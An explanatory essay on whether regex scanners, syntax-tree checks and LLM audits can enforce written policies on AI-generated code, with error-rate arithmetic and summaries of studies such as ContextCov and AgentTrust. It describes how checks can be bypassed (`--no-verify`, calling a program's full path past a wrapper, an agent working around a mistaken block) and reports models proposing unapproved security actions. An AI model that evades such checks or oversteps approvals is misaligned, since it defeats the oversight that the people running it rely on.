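# Can runtime regex scanners reliably enforce written policies on AI-generated code and documents?

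## What a regex scanner does and what enforcing a written policy requires

A regex scanner searches text for fixed patterns of characters and flags or blocks whatever matches. Programmers have searched source code this way since the 1970s, and many organisations now run such scanners on artefacts produced by AI systems, such as program files, code changes and letters to customers. The rules for these artefacts usually exist as a written policy, which states in ordinary language what code or documents must or must not contain. A typical rule is "Do not log customers' email addresses." Before a scanner can check that rule, somebody has to turn it into a pattern, and people who work on the problem disagree about how much of the rule the pattern captures.

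### What a regular expression matches

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of character strings. For example, `r[aeiou]+` matches a lowercase r followed by one or more lowercase vowels, so it finds "ree" in "green" and "roa" in "road" but nothing in "rhythm". Stephen Kleene showed in the 1950s that every such expression corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads text one character at a time and keeps only its current state. A regex in the strict sense therefore cannot check that brackets nested to any depth all close. Modern regex engines have extra features that go past this limit, but those features still test only which characters appear where. Some tools also have practical limits. The classic Unix search tool grep applies its pattern to each line separately, and Regular-Expressions.info's *What Is grep?*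 points out that a match therefore cannot cross a line break.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance-software company Vanta, used a regex scorer on code written by AI models. Its authors report that the scorer had no parser (the component that turns program text into a structure of calls, assignments and conditions), no type information, and no way to work out a setting's final value. It could not trace a variable to its default or distinguish code that uses a forbidden value from a guard that rejects it. The authors kept the scorer this crude on purpose because they regard it as representative of how teams scan source text for compliance.

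A syntax-tree check runs on the parsed structure of the code, so it can distinguish a call from a comment. *Stop grepping code*, a blog post by Semgrep, which sells such a tool, reports that plain text search missed calls whose layout had changed and returned comments and hard-coded strings. Semgrep's tool can also work out some values. In an example from its documentation, a search for the number 2 finds `y = x + 1` where `x` is 1. Regex scans and syntax-tree checks are both mechanical checks, meaning that they give the same result for the same input and don't use a language model.

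In an LLM audit, a language model reads the artefact against the policy and judges compliance by meaning. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an example from industry. One AI agent turns the written requirements into a cleaned list of rules. Another derives concrete points from each rule, such as prohibited values or minimum lengths, and compares them with the source code, the configuration and the calls between files. However, a model may judge the same file differently on another run.

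### One rule, one pattern, four lines of code

A programmer might enforce the rule about email addresses with the pattern `log.*email`, which matches any line with the letters "log" somewhere before "email". Here are four lines from an invented shop's code.

| Line of code | Does the pattern match? | Does the line break the rule? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `logger.info(f"Receipt sent to {customer.email}")` | yes | yes | true hit |
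| `# Do not log customers' email addresses` | yes | no | false positive |
| `logger.info(f"Receipt sent to {contact}")` | no | yes | false negative |
| `logger.info(f"Receipt sent for order {order.id}")` | no | no | correct pass |

The scanner flags the comment for mentioning the rule, though the comment is there to remind programmers of it. The line with `contact` breaks the rule because an earlier line in the same file reads `contact = customer.email`, but the text of the log call doesn't show this.

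A more careful programmer would write `logger\..*email`. This pattern doesn't flag the comment or a harmless call such as `login(email, password)`, which the looser pattern flags. But it misses `log.info(customer.email)` in any module where someone named the logger `log`, and it still misses the line with `contact`. Adding `contact` to the pattern would catch that line but also flag harmless log entries about the contact form. Each change fixes some errors and introduces others. Some changes are well worth making, but none lets the pattern check a variable's value.

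*CWE-532*, security advice from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives a similar example, a Python filter that replaces whatever follows `password=` in a log message. The filter works only if every module writes the string the same way, so a message with `pass=` or `pass:` still prints the password in plain text. Other tools trace data through a program. GitHub's *Clear-text logging of sensitive information*, a ready-made query for JavaScript, belongs to a class of queries that report the path a value takes to the place where it does harm, whatever names it has on the way.

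Prose is even harder to check with a pattern. Suppose a firm forbids letters that promise a customer a particular outcome, and its scanner looks for "guarantee", "promise" and "assure". A generated letter includes the sentence "You can book the holiday now, because the refund will be in your account by Friday." This is plainly a promise, but the scanner misses it because it uses none of the listed words. Copes describes the same limit in *Git hooks for AI engineering*, where he discusses commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change. He writes that a script can catch an empty message or one that starts with a phrase from a short denylist, but it cannot determine whether the message describes the change accurately.

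### Where a check can run, and what happens on a match

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, and its work can be checked at several points. A runtime check runs while the agent works or before anyone accepts its output. It is usually a hook, a small program that other software starts automatically at a fixed moment.

A runtime scanner is first useful just before a command runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can inspect each proposed command and block it by exiting with code 2. By default, almost any other failure lets the command through, including exit code 1 (the conventional Unix signal for failure), a timeout, or a mistyped path that keeps the hook from starting. An administrator can change a setting so that these failures block the command instead. Without that setting, a policy hook may enforce nothing even though it is still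 in the configuration file. Anthropic also calls the filter that decides which commands trigger a hook "best-effort" and advises users to put hard prohibitions in the separate permission system.

When a hook runs after an edit, the file has already changed. The hook can send a message back to the model, but the repair then depends on how the model responds.

A check can next run at the commit, when a version-control program such as Git records a change in the project's history. Git runs a pre-commit hook and abandons the commit if the hook fails, but anyone can skip the hook by adding `--no-verify` to the command. Copes warns that slow hooks teach people and agents to skip them, so he moves the longer checks to the push, when commits leave the machine. A shared server can also run its own check, called a pre-receive hook, when the commits arrive. If that hook fails, Git updates nothing on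 the server, which makes it the natural place for a rule that nobody should be able to bypass locally.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes one person's private repository of notes, job applications and scripts, which three AI agent tools edited every day. A regex guard inspected each shell command and could block it. After an edit, a hook in one of the tools printed a reminder about related documents. Each commit had to pass 17 mechanical checks on things such as file sizes, dead links, forbidden punctuation and secret patterns. Once a month, an LLM audited the documentation and reported what had gone out of date.

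Deciding what a check looks for is separate from deciding what it does when it finds a match. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three levels that Sentinel, a policy tool for managing computing infrastructure, can apply to a rule without changing the rule's text. At the advisory level, a failed rule produces a warning. At the soft mandatory level, it stops the action unless someone overrides it, and the override ties that person to the decision. At the hard mandatory level, the only way past the rule is to remove it.

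Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes a comparable scale for Gatekeeper, which checks configurations before a cluster of computers accepts them. Gatekeeper can deny a configuration, warn about it, or do a dry run that records violations without interfering. The action can also differ by location. Open Policy Agent's *Enforcement points in Gatekeeper* describes a case in which a team lets a new rule deny during early tests but only warn at the live cluster, so that a faulty rule does not block legitimate work there.

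Much of the argument over regex scanners is about whether they should report matches or block them. The pattern `log.*email` also matches a comment that says not to log email addresses. If the scanner only reports matches, a reviewer spends a few seconds on that comment. If it blocks them, a programmer cannot write down the rule in the file where it applies.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a compliant artefact that the check flags, and a false negative is a violation that the check passes. Recall is the share of real violations that the check flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant artefacts that the check flags. A check can have a low false-positive rate and still have very poor precision.

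Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 artefacts, of which 50 break a rule and 950 comply. The scanner has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. It catches 30 violations and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 950 compliant artefacts, which makes about 48 false alarms. Of roughly 78 flags, 30 are real, so precision is about 39%. In general:

precision = (recall × share of violations) ÷ (recall × share of violations + false-positive rate × share of compliant artefacts)

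This formula includes the base rate, the share of items that violate the policy, which the scanner does not control. If the two error rates stay the same, precision falls sharply as violations become rarer.

| Violations per 1,000 artefacts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 50 | 30 | about 48 | 39% |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.6 on average | about 50 | 1.2% |

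Better recall does little to improve precision. A scanner that caught all 50 violations in the original example would still raise 48 false alarms, so its precision would reach only 51%. For 90% of flags to be real violations at a recall of 0.6, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.35%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the example scanner classifies about 93% of the artefacts correctly, while one that never flagged anything would be right on 95%.

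Violations can be rare in practice. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* reports roughly even odds, set before the test, that at least one of its generated file-upload programs would write a user's email address to its log. All six programs logged only document identifiers. When nothing in a batch breaks the rule, every flag is a false positive, however good the pattern is.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision, because a reviewer can estimate precision by checking the flags, but estimating recall requires knowing about violations that raised no flag. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi therefore assembled an answer key of 47 statements known to be out of date and 20 errors planted by hand before testing the monthly LLM audit. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* had human reviewers check everything the regex scorer failed but only part of what it passed, and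 the paper acknowledges that how often the scorer passed a violation is therefore unknown. An organisation that reviews only its scanner's flags also cannot know how often the scanner misses violations.

### What "reliably enforce" would have to mean

A scanner reliably enforces a written policy if it misses few violations, wrongly stops little compliant work, and has rules that cover the policy. How few is few enough depends on the rule. A single leaked password may be unacceptable, whereas an organisation can tolerate a handful of letters in the wrong tone. Either of two faults would make the scanner in the invented example fail as a gate. It misses 20 of 50 violations, and it stops more compliant artefacts than non-compliant ones. It might still be useful if it only reported matches to a patient reviewer.

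Gaps in coverage are easy to overlook because recall and precision measure performance only on the rules that somebody thought to write down. The Vanta study first searched 16 generated programs for four insecure acts, including personal data in logs, and found no real violations; every flag the scorer raised was false. The researchers suspected that the list was incomplete, so they added five classes of insecure act and searched the same unchanged files again. They found three serious defects that even a perfect scanner would have missed with the original list. One was a debugging console that let outsiders run their own code on the server. Another program gave documents to anyone who requested them.

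There are three views on how to get closer to this standard. Some authors trust mechanical checks first. *AIRA* (2026), for example, proposes an audit built on fixed checks because a language model passed files that a static scanner had failed. Others trust checks that judge by meaning, and *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* concludes that semantic checks have to replace the pattern scorer. A third group would assign each rule to the check that fits it. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) supports this approach with a step that tags each rule by whether it has an objective pass-fail test.

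## Why some favour mechanical checks

People who put mechanical checks first do so because a rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. A hook runs regardless, because it is started by the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply-chain security for coding agents, explains that when a hook blocks a command, the model receives the hook's message in place of the command's result and can retry with a corrected command. For example, a model that receives the message "this project uses pnpm, not npm" can replace npm with pnpm.

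Mechanical checks also give consistent verdicts. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) considers three designs for checking the plans that language models draft for security teams. Rules in the prompt leave no repeatable record of what went wrong, and their effect can change when the provider updates the model. A second model acting as judge gives a structured verdict, but it makes errors of its own, so somebody has to audit it. The paper's system uses a rule engine because it treats the same plan the same way every time and records which rule it applied.

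Rylan, who helps maintain NVIDIA's design system Elements, argues for mechanical checks from experience. The project has about sixty-five custom lint rules, small programs that each look for one kind of mistake in source code. One rule catches colours written as hexadecimal codes instead of the system's named values. Six others cover a single migration away from old attributes, packages and icon names. Rylan thinks a lazier project would have made each rule a bullet point in AGENTS.md. Nearly every rule has its own test, so the maintainers can check whether it still works.

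### How unevenly agents follow prose rules

None of this would matter much if agents reliably followed their instruction files. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much compliance depends on a rule's wording. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories that already had an instruction file and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` directly below the `def` line of every Python function the agent added or changed.

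The rule came in four styles. The prescriptive version was a plain order to add the comment. The explanatory version added that an audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibitive version began "Never add or modify a Python function without". Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times in each style, for a total of 4,128 sessions. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent had touched carried the comment.

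| Model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Opus 5, the only statistically significant differences were between the conditional version and the two direct orders. Sonnet 5 was far more sensitive to wording, and its compliance fell from 71.6% to 17.3% when the order became a prohibition. The two open-weight models ran only on a different harness, qwen-code, so it is unclear whether the model or the harness explains their very low scores.

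The exact percentages apply only to one rule, tested with one sentence per style of wording. The scoring was also strict, since an agent that added the comment to nine out of ten functions failed. But the rule was very simple, and the best model under the best wording still broke it in more than a fifth of sessions. Tsuchida and colleagues chose the rule because a program could score it, and a similar program run at commit time could have caught the missing comments.

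Averages like these can hide how the failures are distributed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that violations concentrate in instructions that agents essentially never follow. A team that spot-checks a few rules may pick ones its agents obey and conclude that they obey the rest. The paper recommends automated checks that run continuously and target the kinds of instruction agents follow least reliably.

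Other research offers little evidence that rewriting the file would fix the problem. In the literature review for a six-week repository study, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a 1,650-session experiment in which the file's length, its ordering and conflicting instructions had no significant effect on how well agents followed it. The same review cites a study in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that individually improved agents' performance. That finding is in tension with Sonnet 5's 17.3%, although task performance and obedience to a rule are different measures.

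Including a policy's rules in the prompt can even increase violations. Barbieri and colleagues asked two models to draft responses to 200 real incidents from a financial-sector organisation's security operations centre. For each incident, the models chose from five permitted actions, such as isolating a computer from the network. Two of the five needed approval, and the prompt always marked which ones. In half the runs, the prompt also spelled out the policy's rules. Adding the rules lowered the share of plans with a violation from 54% to 47% for gpt-5.2 but raised it from 36% to 87% for claude-sonnet-4-6. Three reruns of the evaluation gave a similarly high rate for claude-sonnet-4-6. The researchers suggest several possible causes but don't settle on one.

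Their rule engine then removed 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans, and no plan lost any step that human analysts had taken in the same incident. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because removing these actions could not reduce the overlap with the analysts' work. The engine removed 431 host restorations and 35 host isolations, exactly the numbers that the models had proposed and the analysts had not carried out. Some of the removed actions may also have been legitimate, because the released data did not include the organisation's own approval records.

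The engine's task was also easier than a text scanner's. Its input was a list of action names from a fixed catalogue, so it didn't have to interpret sentences or code. One of its four rules did depend on text patterns. It searched recorded commands for `bash -i` and `/dev/tcp/`, which are signs that an attacker has opened a remote shell. None of the 200 incidents triggered that rule.

Numerical limits are even easier to enforce mechanically, because counting requires no judgement. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. One system enforced its limits in the surrounding program, and no phase of its work exceeded them. The other stated its rules only in the prompt, and one phase ran for 67 iterations despite a limit of 30.

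Developers may not know which of their rules have any enforcement behind them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for security rules and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could apply each one without extra code. A model classified the rules, and two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages. Only 4.4% of the rules had such a control when it had to match the rule strictly, and about 16% did under the loosest standard.

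A permission setting can enforce the rule "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. The built-in controls cannot enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they match commands and file paths and do not check what a commit contains. Both rules are ordinary sentences in the same kind of file, which Yan calls a "write-only channel" because a developer who writes a rule there gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it.

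Yan's figures cover only the rules found by searching for words such as "must" and "never", which caught about two-thirds of the rules in a sample of files. The figures measure whether a control exists for each rule, and agents may well follow many rules that have no control. Yan also did not count hooks or scanners that a team would have to write for itself, so the figures do not show that 95% of security rules are impossible to check mechanically. A secret scanner run before each commit could partly enforce the rule about tokens.

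### How ContextCov turns an instruction file into checks

Writing such checks by hand takes time, and *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) proposes generating them from the instruction file. Language models do much of the writing, but most of the finished checks run as ordinary Python code without any model.

ContextCov first extracts each rule along with its context. Suppose a file has a heading "Backend", under it a heading "Testing", and under that the line "Use pytest". Without the headings, the line would seem to cover the whole project. ContextCov parses the file into a tree and keeps the path of headings above each line. A language model then uses that path to rewrite the line as a full statement, such as "Backend tests should use pytest". ContextCov also computes an identifier for each rule from its headings and text, so when somebody edits one section, it regenerates only that section's checks.

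A model then sorts each rule into one of four domains, which determines the kind of check it gets.

| Domain | Example of a rule | How ContextCov checks it | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Never compile with `npm run compile` | It intercepts the command | The command does not run |
| Source | Prefer `async/await` to `then` calls | It queries the syntax tree | The agent gets the file, line and rule |
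| Architecture, mechanical | A folder may contain only certain subfolders | It examines file paths and a graph of imports | The agent gets the file and rule |
| Architecture, by meaning | Do not use another component's storage keys | A language model reads the change | A warning only |

Next, a coding agent writes the check. For the three mechanical domains, this is a short Python program, which ContextCov stores in a file where developers can read, change or disable it. Sharma regards this as a benefit in its own right. A developer who writes "ensure a clean architecture" cannot know how a model will interpret "clean", but can read the resulting check.

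ContextCov checks an agent's commands by intercepting them. When an agent types `npm`, the operating system searches a list of folders for a program with that name. ContextCov puts its own folder, which contains a small wrapper called `npm`, at the front of that list. The wrapper runs the relevant checks on the command. If one fails, it prints the rule and stops without starting the real npm. If they all pass, it runs the real npm with the original arguments. An agent that typed npm's full file path would bypass the wrapper. Sharma presents ContextCov as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not against an attacker.

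Source checks use Tree-sitter, a parser that handles many programming languages. One generated check looks for calls to `then`. The mechanical architecture checks build a map of which modules import which others, then search it for forbidden connections and cycles.

Applying some rules requires judging what code is for. Microsoft's instructions for Visual Studio Code, its code editor, forbid one component from using another's storage keys just to change that other component. To apply this rule, a reader has to know what counts as a storage key and which component owns it. ContextCov gives such rules to a language model along with the changed code. The model's verdict can trigger a warning but cannot block the change, because Sharma wants to avoid stopping good work on an uncertain reading.

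### What the trial of ContextCov measured

Sharma first ran ContextCov on existing code from 723 public repositories. Only one of the 34,374 generated programs had a syntax error, but valid syntax shows only that a check will run, not that it captures the rule. About 30% of the mechanical checks flagged something, compared with 3% of the checks that relied on a model's judgement. Sharma treats the more than 500,000 flags as evidence that code has drifted from its documentation. Some surely are, but a check that flags thousands of lines in an established project may have misread the rule.

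A revised version of the paper added a test with agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks from 12 mostly Python repositories, with instruction files generated for repositories that had none. From these files ContextCov produced 788 checks: 296 on commands, 241 on source code, 158 mechanical checks on architecture and 93 that used a model's judgement.

When the agents had only the instructions in their prompt, 201 of their 300 patches (submitted code changes) were free of violations, or 67.0%. With up to five rounds of feedback from ContextCov, that rose to 265 of 300, or 88.3%.

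The checks didn't appear to reduce the number of tasks agents solved. Agents solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% with prompts alone, a difference of 13 tasks. The p-value was 0.031, but Sharma made three pairwise comparisons without correcting for them. The simplest correction, multiplying by three, raises it to 0.093. The result is good evidence that the checks don't cause a large loss of working code, but weak evidence that they help agents solve more tasks.

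To estimate precision, Sharma sampled 384 flags. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 82.8% of them correct, which leaves 66 false alarms, or about one flag in six. Opus 4.5 had also powered the coding agent that wrote the checks, so it may have made the same errors as the checks, although Sharma compared its judgments with human labels for the same flags. That false alarm rate is tolerable when the agent can read a message and carry on, but more serious when the check blocks a command the agent needs.

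The rise to 88.3% calls for more caution than the precision figure, because the same checks supplied the feedback and scored the result. An agent that keeps receiving a check's error messages should do well on that check. If a check implemented the rule incorrectly, the agent might have changed compliant code to satisfy it, and that change would still have raised the score. The trial shows that agents can use exact error messages to repair their work. It is less certain how much closer the work came to what a project's maintainers wanted, particularly where the instructions had been generated for the test.

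Sharma also did not measure recall. If a generated check covered only the part of a rule that was easy to check, patches that broke the rest of the rule were counted as compliant. The 88.3% is therefore the share of patches in which the checks detected no violation, and the true share of compliant patches could be lower.

A second comparison, with LLM reflection, is harder to use. In that condition, a language model gave feedback on whether a patch followed the instructions, and the paper reports 50.3% compliance, well below prompts alone. But the results table gives identical figures for LLM reflection under both of the paper's yardsticks, 151 of 300 patches and an average of 1.01, and the paper doesn't explain why. This could be chance, but an error in the table is at least as plausible, so the 50.3% is a poor basis for saying that mechanical feedback beats a model's feedback. Sharma also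 reports that ContextCov's feedback cost 3.4 times less than LLM reflection, which fits the design, since most of ContextCov's checks need no model once they exist.

The trial is also weaker evidence about regex scanners than about mechanical checks in general. ContextCov relies mainly on command wrappers, syntax-tree queries and import graphs. The only regular expression in Sharma's description of the design extracts import statements from Go programs, and the test repositories were mostly Python. A regex scanner would also run regardless of what the model did, give the same result for the same input and cost very little. It would not necessarily be as precise, because much of ContextCov's checking depends on structure that a regex scanner does not parse.

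### Reading ambiguous rules strictly

Instruction files are often vague, but a generated check can enforce only one reading. A typical instruction is "Use pnpm", which names a program that installs JavaScript packages, as npm, yarn and bun also do. The rule might forbid only npm or every alternative, and it might apply to the whole repository or to one folder. ContextCov applies the strictest reading and blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere.

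Mechanical checks can stop legitimate work. Sharma gives the example of a developer who meant to forbid npm only in the `/backend` folder but finds it blocked throughout the project. An agent with a good reason to run npm elsewhere then can't do so until somebody changes the rule or adds an exception.

Sharma argues that a wrong block is obvious and a developer who knows the context can override it, while missed violations go unnoticed and together make the code harder to maintain. Security systems likewise refuse a doubtful request until somebody authorises it. Sharma also considers an ambiguous instruction a defect in itself, so each wrong block gives the developer a reason to write the rule more precisely, and the agent can propose the correction.

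I think the point about visibility is right, but it applies best when a person is nearby to deal with a mistaken block. Sharma designed ContextCov for agents that work without real-time supervision. If nobody is watching, a mistaken block may hold up a task for hours, or the agent may find a clumsy way around it.

Letting the agent propose a correction to a rule raises a different problem, because the rule exists to restrain that agent. ContextCov assumes that authorised maintainers write the instructions, so one of them would still have to review the change.

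The harm from a wrong block also varies from rule to rule. Wrongly blocking npm may waste a few minutes, whereas wrongly blocking a security fix could leave a known vulnerability open over a weekend. If wrong blocks are frequent, developers might also learn to switch the checks off, much as Copes warns that people learn to skip slow hooks.

ContextCov doesn't apply the strict policy to every rule. When a rule depends on a model's judgement, as with the storage keys in Visual Studio Code, a suspected violation produces only a warning, and the agent can continue.

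## Why others say a pattern cannot enforce meaning

ContextCov leaves the storage-key rule to a language model because the characters of a storage key don't show which component owns it. Many rules depend on who owns something, what a value means or why somebody is using it, but a pattern matches only characters. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which lets hospital employees use medical information only for certain purposes, such as treatment. A nurse who opens a record out of curiosity may run exactly the same query as one who opens it to treat the patient.

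*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* calls for semantic checks in place of its pattern scorer, based on errors counted in the study. Another argument against patterns doesn't depend on any count.

### Pairs that no pattern can separate

Suppose a helpdesk program and a shop program both contain this line:

`logger.info(f"Request closed: {ref}")`

In the helpdesk program, `ref` holds a ticket number. In the shop's program, it holds the customer's email address, which the shop uses to identify requests. Both programs get the value from another file, and the files containing the log call are identical. The rule "Do not log customers' email addresses" allows the helpdesk's file but forbids the shop's.

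A scanner that reads only this file gets the same input from both programs, so it must flag both or neither. Flagging both produces a false positive for the helpdesk, and flagging neither produces a false negative for the shop.

Now take n pairs of this kind, each with one compliant and one violating artefact. If the scanner flags both members of k pairs and passes the rest, its error rates on these artefacts are:

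false-positive rate + false-negative rate = k/n + (n − k)/n = 1

If a pattern flags 30 of 100 pairs, its error rates are 30% and 70%. A new pattern can change the number flagged, but any decrease in one rate raises the other by the same amount. Flagging at random doesn't help either, because a check that flags each shared text with probability p has expected error rates of p and 1 − p.

A team can still choose whichever error does less harm, but if few programs that contain this line log addresses, most flags will be false alarms.

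Most artefacts have no counterpart with the same text and the opposite compliance status, so the limit on a whole batch is weaker. If 30 of 100 violating artefacts share their text with 30 of 100 compliant ones, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.30. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, but how many depends on how common such pairs are in real work.

### A test of "write more rules"

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested whether adding rules fixes a scanner that makes too many errors. The system it tested inspects each action an AI agent proposes, such as a shell command or a database query, then allows it, allows it with a warning, sends it to a person or blocks it. The results therefore concern agent actions, not documents.

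Yang divides dangerous actions into lexical ones, which contain a telltale string, and semantic ones, which look like harmless actions. The clearest semantic example is `kubectl get secret`, a command that reads stored credentials from a computing cluster. An engineer looking for a fault and a thief stealing credentials can run exactly the same command. Someone can also disguise a harmful action as a routine one.

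The system already had 170 rules, covering areas such as cloud permissions, containers, databases and credential files. Yang consulted the development cases while writing more rules for cloud services, Kubernetes clusters and build pipelines, then tested the new rules on 189 held-out actions. A second person independently labelled these actions, with good agreement. The table gives the percentage of actions that received exactly the right verdict.

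| Kind of action | 170 rules | With the new rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions and secrets | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Build pipelines and infrastructure | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| File-system configuration | 50 | 58 | 79 |
| Shell and persistence | 73 | 77 | 82 |
| Software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Monitoring | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | 29 | 29 | 86 |
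| All 189 actions | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The new rules cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 52.9% to 33.3%, while the share of harmless actions that drew a warning or worse stayed at 22.4%. But they did not improve results for packages, monitoring or databases, and Yang concludes that more rules never would.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Yang labels five of the eight categories semantic, and two of those five, network traffic and build pipelines, improved by 13 and 12 points. The new rules targeted cloud services, clusters and pipelines, so the database and package scores may have stayed flat because few of the rules addressed them. If the new patterns had also caught the attacks' harmless lookalikes, the false-positive rate should have risen.

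The judge's scores support the same conclusion. When two actions look identical but have opposite correct verdicts, no checker can get more than half of such cases right. Opus 4.8 judged 86% of the database actions correctly, so most of them must have differed in something it could read, such as where the data was going, unless it received context that the rules did not. The rules got 29% of these actions right, which is better evidence that such differences are hard to write as patterns than that no pattern could capture them.

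The original rules also did well on 630 actions that were closer to those they had been written for, and not entirely new to them. They scored 95.4%, compared with 91.0% for the best judge working alone. Letting a judge make the rules' verdicts stricter when the judge was confident raised the score to 98.3%. All these figures come from one independent researcher's test sets, and with 189 actions spread over eight categories, a difference of a few points in any one category means little.

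### Bugs with a recurring shape and bugs without one

The evidence on which faults a rule can find is better for source code. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied published security flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to files, the shell and stored passwords. They used 229 of these flaws to write 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, then tested the rules and queries on 217 flaws published later. Both tools read parsed code, not raw text.

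Adding the new rules to the standard ones raised recall on the later flaws from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. The scoring was generous, because a flag anywhere in a file changed by the eventual repair counted as a detection.

The rules worked best when the faulty code had a recurring shape. In a path traversal, for example, a program joins user input to a folder name without checking whether the result leads outside the folder. A rule can look for a join that lacks this check. Both tools found more than 80% of the path traversals among the 446 flaws.

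An incomplete denylist has no distinctive pattern to match. A list of blocked addresses with one missing looks just like a complete list, and only somebody who knows what the author meant to block can see the gap. Semgrep flagged 6 of the 16 flaws of this kind and CodeQL flagged 8, though in some cases the tool may have flagged something else in the same file. Ownership rules were also difficult. When a user requests a conversation by its number, the program has to check that the conversation belongs to that user, but the code may not state who is supposed to own what. Semgrep found 5 of 10 such flaws and CodeQL found 6.

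The 77 flaws that let somebody bypass an authorisation check fell in between. Semgrep found 58% of them and CodeQL found 81%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to CodeQL's queries, which could search the whole surrounding function for a check.

They also ran the rules on a current version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 files, and each tool raised roughly 3,500 flags or more. One reviewer examined 50 flags and judged 6 correct, a precision of 12%. One cause of the false flags was the same problem as with `ref`: most of the rules treat a variable's name as a sign that an attacker controls its value, but in working code, variables with those names often hold trusted values. All six correct flags came from narrow rules, and none came from the rules that fired most often.

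### More context separates some pairs

The argument from pairs shows a limit on what a check can do with a particular view of the artefact. A tool that traces `ref` back to the file that sets it can distinguish the shop from the helpdesk, and so can a regex that scans the log as the program writes it. A pattern for email addresses will match the shop's entries but not the helpdesk's ticket numbers. However, it can check only log calls that run, after somebody has accepted the code.

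A language model given only the shared file has the same limitation as a regex. It may have learned that `ref` usually means a reference number, but it has to apply that guess to both programs.

Studies of vulnerability detection suggest that missing context is a common problem. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and found none that a reader could identify as vulnerable from the function alone. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) found that 99 of the 138 functions in its sample needed outside evidence, but it relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to classify them. Neither figure applies to written policies in general, since many policy rules concern things that are visible in the text itself.

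*VULPO* (2025) gives an example of how context can expose a flaw in code. A driver function uses text from a helper without checking it, although the helper can return nothing when memory runs out. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently classified the code as safe when given only the driver's function, but detected that the check was missing when also given the helper's code.

However, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that naively adding more code as context did not solve the problem. Wider analysis can also be slow. When Zhang and colleagues ran CodeQL's 104 standard security queries on OpenClaw, 21 had not finished after four hours each.

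Some permitted and forbidden actions look identical even when a check reads the whole artefact. The two `kubectl get secret` commands differ only in why somebody ran them, and the evidence for that might be a support ticket or what the person did next. Tschantz and colleagues propose judging purpose by asking whether a sequence of actions fits a plan for the permitted purpose. An auditor could automate this test, but would need a record of the actions and a model of the goal.

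Scanners often fail on documents for a different reason. The letter that promises a refund "by Friday" contains all the evidence, but nobody could list every way to make a promise. A language model can do better than a pattern given the same text, because it doesn't need to have the wording in advance.

### Rice's theorem applies to language models too

Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows that no automatic check can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Never logging an email address is a behavioural property, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a file contains the word "email", which is a property of the text that a regex can decide perfectly.

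Suppose a perfect checker could always determine whether a program ever logs an address. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P with its logging switched off and then logs an address. The new program logs an address if and only if P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

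A language model is also a procedure that runs on a computer, so the theorem applies to it. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that automated code review can never offer a total guarantee. Such review can still be right very often. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) found that leading models came close to specialised tools at predicting whether test programs would finish, but were much worse at producing valid proofs.

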